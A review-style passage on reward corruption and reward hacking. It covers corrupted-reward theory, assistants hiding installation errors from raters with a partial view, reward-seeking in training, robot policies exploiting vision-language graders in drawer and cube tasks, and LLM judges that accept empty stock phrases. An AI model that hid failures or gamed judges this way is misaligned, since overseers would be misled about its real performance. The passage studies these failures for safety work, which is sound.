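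With no restriction on the corruption function, changing the reward channel doesn't help either, because a second camera could also be wrong in exactly the way that keeps the two worlds indistinguishable. Changing the channel differs from changing the environment in the assumptions it lets a developer add. If she has reason to think that a side camera shows a floating hand correctly, she can rule out the world in which a fake grasp passes both views. Assumptions about friction, mass or layout cannot rule it out on their own, because they restrict only T.

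Everitt and colleagues formalize the natural assumption that the channel is wrong in only a few states. They suppose that it is accurate in certain safe states and corrupt in at most q of the others. New environments can then provide evidence, because if a behavior scores well in more than q different states, at least one of the scores must be right. But a systematic flaw doesn't stay within a fixed limit. The hand in front of the camera fools the evaluator whatever the color of the table, so each new scene adds another corrupt state. A developer who relies on a fixed q is therefore assuming that the grader's errors are scattered rather than systematic, which is roughly what she wanted to find out.

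Limiting the number of errors does not always prevent high regret, even in environments that make learning easy. Everitt and colleagues consider two idealized learners. One maximizes the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. They construct problems in which both learners have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, although at most two states are corrupt.

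The cautious learner fails because it settles on a favorite state after exploring. In another possible world with the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The learner can never tell which world it is in, because it only gets information about a state by being in that state.

### Reports from more than one place

Everitt and colleagues show that a system can do much better if it also receives information about states it is not in. They call this decoupled feedback, and write R̂ₛ(s′) for the report on state s′ that the system receives while in state s. For example, a supervisor who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully might tell a robot outside the shower the value of standing in it. A system that watches a human expert choose one route over another also learns something about the states the two routes lead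 to.

Their simplest example has two states and two possible rewards, 0 and 1. At most one state corrupts the reward reports the system receives there.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

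With ordinary feedback, the system can rule out only the rewards (1, 0), because they would make both reports wrong. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out everything except (0, 1), because any other rewards would mean that both states were corrupt.

Under the general theorem, the system can learn the entire true reward function if, for every state s′, it receives a report on s′ either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. A report from a safe state is correct, so the system can rely on it alone. Otherwise, the system takes a majority vote. Of 2q + 1 reports, at most q can be wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with one another. For example, if up to two states may be corrupt, five reports are enough.

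The two-state example has only two reports, while the theorem requires three when q is 1. Two were enough only because they agreed. If they had disagreed, there would have been no way to tell which was correct. The theorem guarantees an answer in a finite expected time, whatever the reports are, but the proof's bound on that time is loose. For 10 states, 4 actions and an average journey of at most 5 steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

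Running one flawed grader in many scenes doesn't meet the condition of having more than 2q reports, where q is the maximum number that can be wrong. Suppose the grader scores the same fake grasp in 100 scenes, and the developer counts these scores as 100 reports on whether that pose is a grasp. If q were 1, she would have far more than she needs. But if the grader misjudges the pose, all 100 reports are wrong, so q is at least 100 and she needs more than 200. If she collects 201 reports with the same error, she needs more than 402, because each repeated error adds one report and raises the number required by two.

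Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without some restriction, a system cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. They consider the limit on q natural for faults that depend on where the system is, like the sensor in the shower. They think other assumptions are probably more suitable for errors of judgment, such as a supervisor's mistaken evaluations.

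The counting argument applies to graders as well as states if the graders fail on different things. When at most one of three graders can be wrong about a given pose, the majority is right. Three cameras mounted side by side would not meet this condition, since a hand that hides the gap from one probably hides it from all three. An engineer who tugs at the object serves as a safe state, so one such report is enough.

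### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with a limited view can produce a systematic error even if every rating is sincere. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people compare two attempts by an AI system without seeing everything it did. Its main example is an assistant that installs graphics software on a user's computer. The assistant can redirect error messages so that the computer discards them. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation.

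In their model, the rater sees observations and forms a belief about what happened. The true return G(s) is the total true reward of a sequence of events s. Suppose each sequence always produces the same observations O(s), and let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that the rater then assigns to the sequence s′. To the rater, the attempt appears to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

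The rater tends to prefer the attempt with the higher apparent return, and more reliably so when the difference is larger. The usual training method assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns the apparent return instead of the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that scores best on this learned return is the one that looks best to the rater on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct the error.

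In a version with made-up numbers, a working installation is worth 1, a failed one −1 and an untouched computer 0. An attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and a trusting user takes silence to mean that nothing changed.

| Policy | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the computer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Try, and show any errors | −.2 | −.2 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −.2 | .4 |

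The best choice is to leave the computer alone, but training on this user's ratings favors hiding the errors.

Lang and colleagues divide the gap between appearance and truth into two parts. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, counting underestimates as zero, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate in the same sense. Then

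$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best must look at least as good as the policy that is best. If it is actually worse, the left side of the equation must be larger for it, so it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. The paper's terms for the two resulting failures are deceptive inflation, in which the behavior appears better than it is, and overjustification, in which the system gives up some true performance to make a good impression. An assistant that fills its output with needlessly detailed logs may be overjustifying. In the table, E⁺ rises from 0 to .6, which counts as deceptive inflation even if the system doesn't intend to deceive.

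The trick in this example, hiding errors, also improves the rating for other programs and operating systems, as long as the user judges by the messages. In a transfer test across fifty machines, users would be satisfied on all of them. Asking the user to open the installed program before rating would expose the failures.

In theory, there are two other ways to correct the ratings. A rater who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct ratings on average, because she would know how often silence meant failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The developer could instead model what the rater can see and what she believes, and account for this when learning from the ratings. This improved performance in small experiments.

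Even with a perfect model of the rater, the ratings may not be enough to determine the true return. The rater's choices depend on the true return only through averages over what the rater thinks may have happened. If two outcomes always look alike and the rater considers them equally likely, making one a point better and the other a point worse changes none of the rater's choices, so the ratings cannot be used to tell which outcome is good. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some settings. In others, it allows arbitrarily large losses.

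### How rewarded behaviors spread in training

In these results, a greater variety of environments does no harm, though it sometimes doesn't help. But variety also affects what a system learns. Training under many kinds of physics discourages tricks that work in only one, which may favor strategies that exploit the grader, since the grader is the same everywhere.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, uses an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviors spread. During training, the model makes a group of attempts at each task. Each attempt then becomes more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

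Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction f of attempts and its rewards are g standard deviations higher than those of the alternatives. Its attempts are then g(1 − f) above the average, and the others are gf below it. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives two pushes of equal size, gf(1 − f), one toward the behavior and one away from the alternatives. The logarithm L of the behavior's odds therefore changes at the rate

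$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g f (1 - f)$$

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The push is about 25 times weaker for a behavior that appears in 1% of attempts than for one that appears in half of them, so a rare exploit can remain rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run and used the equation to predict gains across parts of the reward that targeted different principles. They predicted changes more accurately when they combined a behavior's starting frequency with its reward advantage. The g in the equation refers to observed reward, so an exploit and a real skill with the same g spread equally fast.

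A trait can also spread because it accompanies something that training rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a different tool from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait into selection and transmission. Selection is a covariance that is positive when responses with more of the trait become more likely during training, for whatever reason. Transmission is the change in how strongly the same response shows the trait.

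### A model of reward-seeking

The toy model in *Physics of RL* describes a competition between two ways of earning reward. A model is reward-seeking in an attempt if it reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Otherwise it relies on local skill, meaning habits that work in a particular environment. In environment i, the expected reward is

$$R_i = f_i\, a_i + (1 - f_i)\, b_i$$

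where fᵢ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, aᵢ is the average reward of such attempts and bᵢ is the average reward of the rest. Training increases reward-seeking when a is greater than b. It also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking usually starts out rare, so local skill gets most of the practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with a large advantage and local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves so fast that it soon overtakes the other.

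When a model trains in several environments, what it learns in one may carry over to the others. The post's main example assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers well, while local skill barely transfers. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking takes over once there are enough environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

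A rough calculation with the Beam equation suggests why. If we measure training in units that make 2κηg equal 1, and hold the advantage g constant until local skill catches up, reward-seeking needs about 108 units to grow from 1% of attempts to half of them. If local skill needs 20 units of practice in an environment to catch up there, then with only one environment it catches up long before reward-seeking has spread.

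If the same amount of training is divided among n environments and everything the model learns about reward-seeking carries over, reward-seeking still needs 108 units in total. The model has to learn the local skills separately in each environment, so they need 20n units. Reward-seeking is therefore learned first when there are six or more environments. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 1,013 units and is learned first only with 51 or more environments, so making it ten times rarer at the start raises the number of environments required roughly tenfold. If the local skills carried over equally well, they would need only 20 units in total, and the number of environments would make no difference.

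The post reports the same pattern in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, in which the amount of transfer between two environments depended on how similar they were. Its author warns against taking the details seriously. The model assumes, probably falsely, that getting better at a task without thinking about the reward does not improve the reward-seeking version of the skill. It also classifies each attempt as either entirely reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all.

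The framework from Apollo Research, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, leads to a similar prediction. For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The limit on computation plausibly matters because, as in the calculation above, adding environments leaves less practice for each. The team verified the framework on several training pipelines and models, which supports its account of how traits change, but the prediction about reward-seeking also depends on how well reward-seeking transfers in a given training run.

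*Physics of RL* proposes experiments to measure how far reward-seeking reasoning and local skills carry over between environments. Researchers would first train a language model to reason about reward at a chosen starting rate, then train it in one or more environments and compare how far each carries over. The paper says that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in practice without anyone deliberately training it in, but that it doesn't emerge everywhere. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for it in the open model Olmo 3 and did not reproduce an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

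### Arithmetic also transfers

A commenter on *Physics of RL* decided that reward-seeking can't be defined as behavior that works across many environments, because arithmetic probably does too and isn't reward-seeking. Someone replied in agreement and guessed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for are general in the same way.

This weakens the argument that variety favors reward-seeking specifically. Varied training should also favor planning, reading instructions carefully and checking one's own work. If these skills are already common when training starts, then under the Beam equation they have a large head start over a rare habit of thinking about the grader. The post's model treats everything other than reward-seeking as local, so it leaves out what may be reward-seeking's strongest competitor.

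The commenter who brought up arithmetic also pointed out that the model doesn't account for how much learning and reasoning each strategy takes. A system that knows the grader rewards correct proofs still has to be able to write one. If reward-seeking helps only by drawing on skills the system needs anyway, training may favor those skills alone and drop the extra reasoning about reward. But one general strategy might be easier to learn than hundreds of local ones, which would favor reward-seeking even if it were very rare at the start.

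Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary intermediate reasoning, but that several related goals share these advantages. So even if variety favors general strategies, we can't predict from that alone which of these goals a system will end up with.

### Reward-seeking and exploiting are different things

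Reward-seeking describes how a system arrives at its behavior, and exploiting describes whether the behavior earns its score through a flaw. *Physics of RL* states in its discussion that its model is not meant to separate good behavior from bad. Systems that seek reward and systems that don't can both earn their scores with or without exploiting a flaw.

| | Does what the designers wanted | Exploits the grader |
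|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the reward | A model asks what a good grader would reward, and does that | A model works out that the grader reads only the log, and hides an error |
| Does not reason about the reward | A robot arm learns to push a puck to its target | A robot hand learns to hover in front of the camera |

The robot hand needed no concept of a camera or an evaluator, because some of its early movements happened to look like grasps and training made them more common. So finding that a system does not think about its grader doesn't show that it isn't exploiting it. A system that does think about its grader may also behave well as long as good work is the easiest way to get a high score.

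The distinction also affects what a transfer test can detect. When an environment-specific exploit stops working, a reward-seeking system might look for another flaw, using a physics bug in one environment and a careless success check in the next. The strategy would transfer even though no single exploit did. If such a system found a usable flaw in half of all new environments, the chance of a high score in a new environment after an environment-specific exploit would be .5, instead of the .1 in the earlier example. One success would then raise the probability of a legitimate solution from .70 to only .77, instead of .85.

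## Robot experiments in which an exploit of a visual grader carried over to hardware

The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to testing the argument directly. An exploit learned in simulation carried over to a real arm. The researchers measured the drawers separately in every run, so we can compare the score with the behavior and the true outcome.

### Training against a grader that confuses drawers

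The simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed run counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator determined both outcomes from the drawer positions, which the grader never received.

The grader was Robometer, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text as input). Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *Robometer*) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For the drawer task, Robometer received eight frames from a third-person camera and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the last frame.

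The policy had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. In 512 test runs, it opened the correct drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice episodes. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy in the same way but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They also trained it against RoboReward-8B, a second vision-language grader, and with the full method Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer. That method rewards progress at every step and ends an episode when the grader detects success.

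| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer, recommended method | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Actual opening of the drawer (control) | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Only the control raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. The team later repeated the Robometer and control training with three new runs each. Across all sixteen Robometer and control runs, the smallest increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer was 7.4 points, and the largest under the control was 4.1. If the choice of reward made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely about once in 6,400 times. Wrong-drawer failures also rose by more than 10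 points in each of the three RoboReward-8B runs.

The gain in success under Robometer was 10.0 points over the eight runs, but in about half of the extra successes the arm opened the middle drawer and also pulled out the upper one. In the control, this happened in about a quarter of the extra successes.

A second initial policy, tested on a different drawer layout, showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Robometer training produced 5.3 ± 2.8 points more wrong-drawer failures than its control. This policy had already trained against both graders, so it is weaker evidence about how the exploit starts. Luo and colleagues also compared this policy's runs from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the runs that had achieved nothing, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures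 became successes. The exploit mostly replaced runs that had achieved nothing, so success could rise at the same time.

### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran three of the Robometer policies, three of the control policies and the initial policy on a Franka Research 3, a commercial robot arm, without further training. They ran 40 trials of each trained policy and 120 of the initial policy, randomizing the order within each round. A success now meant opening the middle drawer at least 6 cm.

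| Policy | Trials | Opened the right drawer | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on actual opening (control) | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The three Robometer policies had wrong-drawer failures in 9, 11 and 9 of their 40 trials, and the three control policies in 3, 5 and 4. The wrong-drawer rates of the two groups differed by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0), a comparison the team had chosen before the first trial. The difference in success rates between the groups could easily be due to chance. In an earlier hardware test with only one policy per reward, the wrong-drawer rate was also higher for the Robometer policy (37.5%) than for the control (17.5%), but that test was too small to be conclusive.

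Luo and colleagues had Robometer score videos of the trials to test whether the grader would still reward this behavior on real images. For the initial policy, the average score was .59 for wrong-drawer failures, .34 for successes, .01 for other failures and .10 for all trials. With only 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer failures, the ranking of those two groups is uncertain. But the gap between wrong-drawer failures and the overall average is too large to be an accident of the small sample (the gap's interval is .31 to .67).

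On the real arm, the Robometer policies opened the right drawer no more often than the control policies, and they opened the wrong one more than twice as often. If Robometer's average score for each kind of outcome is the same for the trained policies as for the initial one, the figures above imply mean scores on the real arm of about .09 for the initial policy, .13 for the control policies and .21 for the Robometer policies. A developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that the training had transferred well and that the Robometer policies were the best of the three groups.

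The move to hardware changed the mechanics of the arm and replaced rendered images with real ones. But the team built the real scene as a full-scale copy of the simulated one, with the cabinet and cameras in matching positions, so the grader's images showed the task from the same angle. Nobody has tested these policies with a different cabinet or viewpoint. The experiment shows that an exploit of a grader can survive this kind of transfer, but one hardware task and three policies per reward are too few to estimate how often that happens.

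### Why the usual checks did not catch it

Robometer passed two checks that developers commonly make before they trust a learned grader. It separated successes from failures, and success rose during training.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has .5. On the initial policy's simulated runs, Robometer's AUROC was .850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was .539, barely better than guessing, and against all other failures it was .914. The overall figure is a weighted average of these two, with weights equal to each group's share of the failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, so

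$$.850 \approx \frac{72}{424} \times .539 + \frac{352}{424} \times .914$$

In most failures, the arm achieved little, which is easy to recognize. A grader that ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success would still have reached an overall AUROC of about .76 on these runs.

To find out what Robometer was missing, Luo and colleagues kept the recorded frames and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", every group's average score fell below .02, so the scores did depend on the kind of action. With "open the top drawer", the runs that opened the top drawer should have scored higher than the others, but they averaged .60, while runs that opened the middle drawer averaged .75. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer runs slightly higher, with an average of 4.91 compared with 4.83 on its five-point scale.

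Both graders responded when a drawer opened, largely regardless of which drawer the instruction named. Dynamics randomization would not have discouraged a policy from exploiting this error.

### How a failure can grow along with success

Training made one failure more common even though the grader scored it slightly below success. Luo and colleagues explain this with a known result about training that penalizes a policy for diverging from its initial version.

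Let τ stand for one complete run, π₀(τ) for its probability under the initial policy and r(τ) for its score. Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The first term is the average score. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β is the price of moving. The probabilities must add up to one, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero:

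$$r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(τ) gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each run keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This is called an exponential tilt.

A rough estimate of the tilt's effect on the drawer task uses β = 0.5, chosen for illustration, and replaces each run's score with the average for its kind of outcome. The published averages are .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-drawer failures and .32 for all runs, which implies about .18 for the other failures.

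| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | .64 | 3.60 | .62 | 30% |
| Wrong-drawer failure | 14% | .61 | 3.39 | .48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | .18 | 1.43 | .98 | 47% |

After actual training the shares were about 27% and 25%, so even this crude version reproduces the pattern. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common because they score far above runs in which nothing happened.

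With a large β, meaning gentle optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average over all runs, even if it scores lower than success. Luo and colleagues also applied the tilt to the individual scores, with β set to match the reward gain from training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Some error is expected because the tilt can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviors occur, while full training also creates new ones.

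Stronger optimization can reduce success, even though successful runs had a higher average score than wrong-drawer failures (.64 versus .61). As β shrinks, the outcome depends on which runs get the very highest scores. In the experiment with the second initial policy, Robometer scored 20,992 runs, and 13 of its top 16 were wrong-drawer failures. The team also tried a restricted kind of training that kept the policy fixed and learned only which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into it. In one of these training runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer counting real successes would have noticed that drop, but would have seen nothing wrong under gentler optimization, where successes increased.

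Luo and colleagues trained 20 policies in this restricted way, on two tasks and with two graders, and failures with the wrong object clearly increased in only 11 of them. This happened in all five runs that trained on the drawer task with Robometer, and in none of the six that used the other grader, LIV, which compares the final image with the text of the instruction.

### A stacking task in which the exploit depended on the scene

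In the second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and color had little effect. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer's average scores for completed stacks were higher for one of the two positions.

| | Robot stacked the target | Robot stacked the near-red decoy |
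|---|---|---|
| Cube came from the first position | .55 | .52 |
| Cube came from the second position | .73 | .67 |

The position changed the score by 0.15 or more, while the identity of the cube changed it by only 0.03 to 0.06. Luo and colleagues used such scores to predict, before training, whether the exploit would grow in each of three arrangements. They then trained three policies against Robometer in each arrangement.

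| Scenes used in training | Wrong-cube stacks before | Wrong-cube stacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy in second | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two arrangements where the exploit disappeared, success rose to 88% and 84%. Policies trained on actual success stopped stacking the decoy in all three arrangements.

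The tilt explains why such small differences in score had such large effects. If we again use average scores, the ratio of wrong-cube stacks (W) to correct ones (S) changes to

$$\frac{p_\beta(W)}{p_\beta(S)} = \frac{p_0(W)}{p_0(S)}\; e^{(\bar r_W - \bar r_S)/\beta}$$

where the barred letters are the average scores. In the first arrangement the decoy's advantage is .67 − .55 = .12. With β = 0.1, a value picked for illustration, this multiplies the ratio by about 3.3. In the second arrangement the decoy is behind by .52 to .73, and the same β multiplies the ratio by about .12.

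The simple rule from the drawer task would have failed here, because training eliminated wrong-cube stacks in the second arrangement even though they scored .52, well above the average run's .34. Luo and colleagues instead compare each outcome with the runs it would replace. If a policy chooses by position, stacking the decoy can only replace stacking the target, so they compare wrong-cube stacks with correct ones. They chose this comparison before training, which makes their predictions a fair test. But a developer with a new task would have to work out which outcomes to compare, and might get it wrong.

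The third arrangement matters most for transfer tests. It has the target in the same place as the first arrangement, in which the exploit became dominant, and differs only in that some training scenes had a blue decoy. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube an average score below .2, so reaching for the second position earned little in those scenes. Because the policy chose one position for both kinds of scene, it learned to reach for the first, and wrong-cube stacks disappeared from the near-red scenes too. Changing the scene removed an exploit of a shared grader in this case because the grader's error depended on the decoy's color.

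The new scenes did not fix the grader, which would still give .67 to a near-red decoy in the second position. A developer might not notice this flaw by swapping the cubes and watching the score. If she trained a policy in the first arrangement, where it learned to reach for the second position, and then swapped the cubes as a transfer test, the policy would probably stack the right cube by luck. Its score would be about .73 instead of .67, and she would conclude that the policy had transferred successfully. She could find the flaw by comparing the two positions' scores in each layout. The higher score should switch positions when the cubes do, but Robometer scored the same position higher in both layouts.

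### False positives in other robot graders

In *RoboReward* (2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced the second grader from the drawer experiment. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot recordings, each with a human-verified progress score from 1 to 5. RoboReward-8B was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using different sources of reward, and tested each trained policy in 20 trials.

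| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed closed and to another in which the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. Its description of the first video was that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box along. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a run that opened the drawer. These examples show that the grader can score failures too high and successes too low, but not that the policy learned to exploit these errors. A reward that is merely noisy would also slow learning.

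Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that a grader's ordinary accuracy predicts how well policies trained against it will perform. In simulation, they trained policies against graders of varying quality and found a correlation of .83 between a grader's accuracy and the resulting policy's success. The ordering was the same on the real arm. This is compatible with the drawer experiment, where both graders raised success. Accuracy averaged over many recordings may predict how much success a grader will produce but be a poor predictor of which failure will also become more common. In the restricted drawer training with Robometer, the growth of wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of .80 with how far those failures initially scored above the average run, but only .10 with how well the grader initially distinguished them from successes.

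Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, had reported this weakness in RoboReward before anyone found it in Robometer. When they trained a real arm with each grader, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. Success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, it stayed at 20% with RoboReward and reached 70% with Robometer. They credit Robometer's advantage partly to training examples that pair a video with the instruction for a different task, for which the grader learns to report no progress. RoboReward's training data also included mismatched instructions.

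Such examples evidently weren't enough for the drawer task. Two tasks drawn from a million recordings usually differ in more than the object, so a grader can learn to reject most mismatches by recognizing the type of action. Luo and colleagues recommend training graders on examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. Switching graders may not remove an exploit. Robometer did much better than RoboReward in its developers' tests, but both graders rewarded the same mistake in the drawer task.

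Other exploits are easier to spot. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a general-purpose vision-language model to detect success. The model often classified attempts as successful while the arm was still lifting the nut. Over five training runs, the reward kept rising but the arm never completed the task. A developer could discover this problem by watching a few episodes. With the drawers, she would see more successes than before, and would have to sort the remaining failures by type to notice that one type was increasing.

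It is hard to say how common either pattern is. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month before the drawer results, surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behavior. It found that researchers had measured each method's accuracy on runs that did not come from a policy trained against that method. Training moves a policy toward behavior that the grader wrongly rewards, so accuracy on ordinary runs can overstate how reliable the grader will be as a reward. The survey also found no shared benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit each grader. Luo and colleagues measured this for a few graders on two tasks, both with a plausible wrong object within the robot's reach.

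## Experiments that train language models against fallible judges and raters

The grader for a language model may cover almost everything the model does, whereas a robot's camera covers one workspace. Developers can grade some tasks with a formula or a unit test, but for the rest they often rely on people or on a second language model, called the judge. The judge usually receives a fixed template filled in with the question, the response and sometimes a correct reference answer, and it returns yes or no. The same judge can supply the reward for arithmetic, law and history in one training run. Human raters also grade chatbot responses on many subjects, either directly or through a reward model, which is a grader trained on their choices. If we treat the questions as the environment, switching from algebra to history changes the environment a lot but leaves the grader the same.

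### A judge that accepted empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a shared-channel exploit by accident. They were training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, and a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer. In one run the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) because the model had stopped answering and wrote only a phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. On 5,000 further questions from the same collection, 94% of its responses were the same short heading, and the judge marked about 90% of all its responses correct.

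The team then submitted ten responses of this kind (punctuation, a blank space and stock opening phrases in several languages) to twelve judges on five sets of questions. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten responses for five of the judges.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | Open-domain reasoning | Grade-school arithmetic | High-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
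|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

In the failed run, new questions were a poor test of transfer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the heading that the policy had settled on for 67% of the mixed-subject questions, 68% of the open-domain ones, 91% of the grade-school arithmetic, 88% of the high-school mathematics and 82% of the competition problems. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had learned to reason in general. One clue that it had not is that the scores hardly depend on difficulty. The acceptance rate was only nine points lower on competition mathematics than on arithmetic, while a model that really solved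 the problems would probably show a much larger drop.

The same change of subject would have been a good test with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank response 58% of the time on high-school mathematics and 56% on competition mathematics, but never on the mixed-subject questions, so an exploit that a policy learned on mathematics would have failed when the developer changed the subject. In the Bayesian argument, this means that d, the probability that the grader's error depends on the change, was high for this judge and low for Qwen2.5-72B. Both judges graded the same questions, so a developer can't estimate d from the questions alone.

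These rates measure how often a given empty response would pass, but they don't show that a model would learn to produce it in training, since the failed run used only one judge.

### Repairing the judge

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem. On 500 responses that the researchers graded by hand, Qwen2.5-72B had a Cohen's kappa of .88 with the human verdicts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored .90, although its average false-positive rate on the empty responses was less than a quarter of Qwen2.5-72B's. Such samples consist of real attempts at an answer, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how a model will grade responses that make no attempt.

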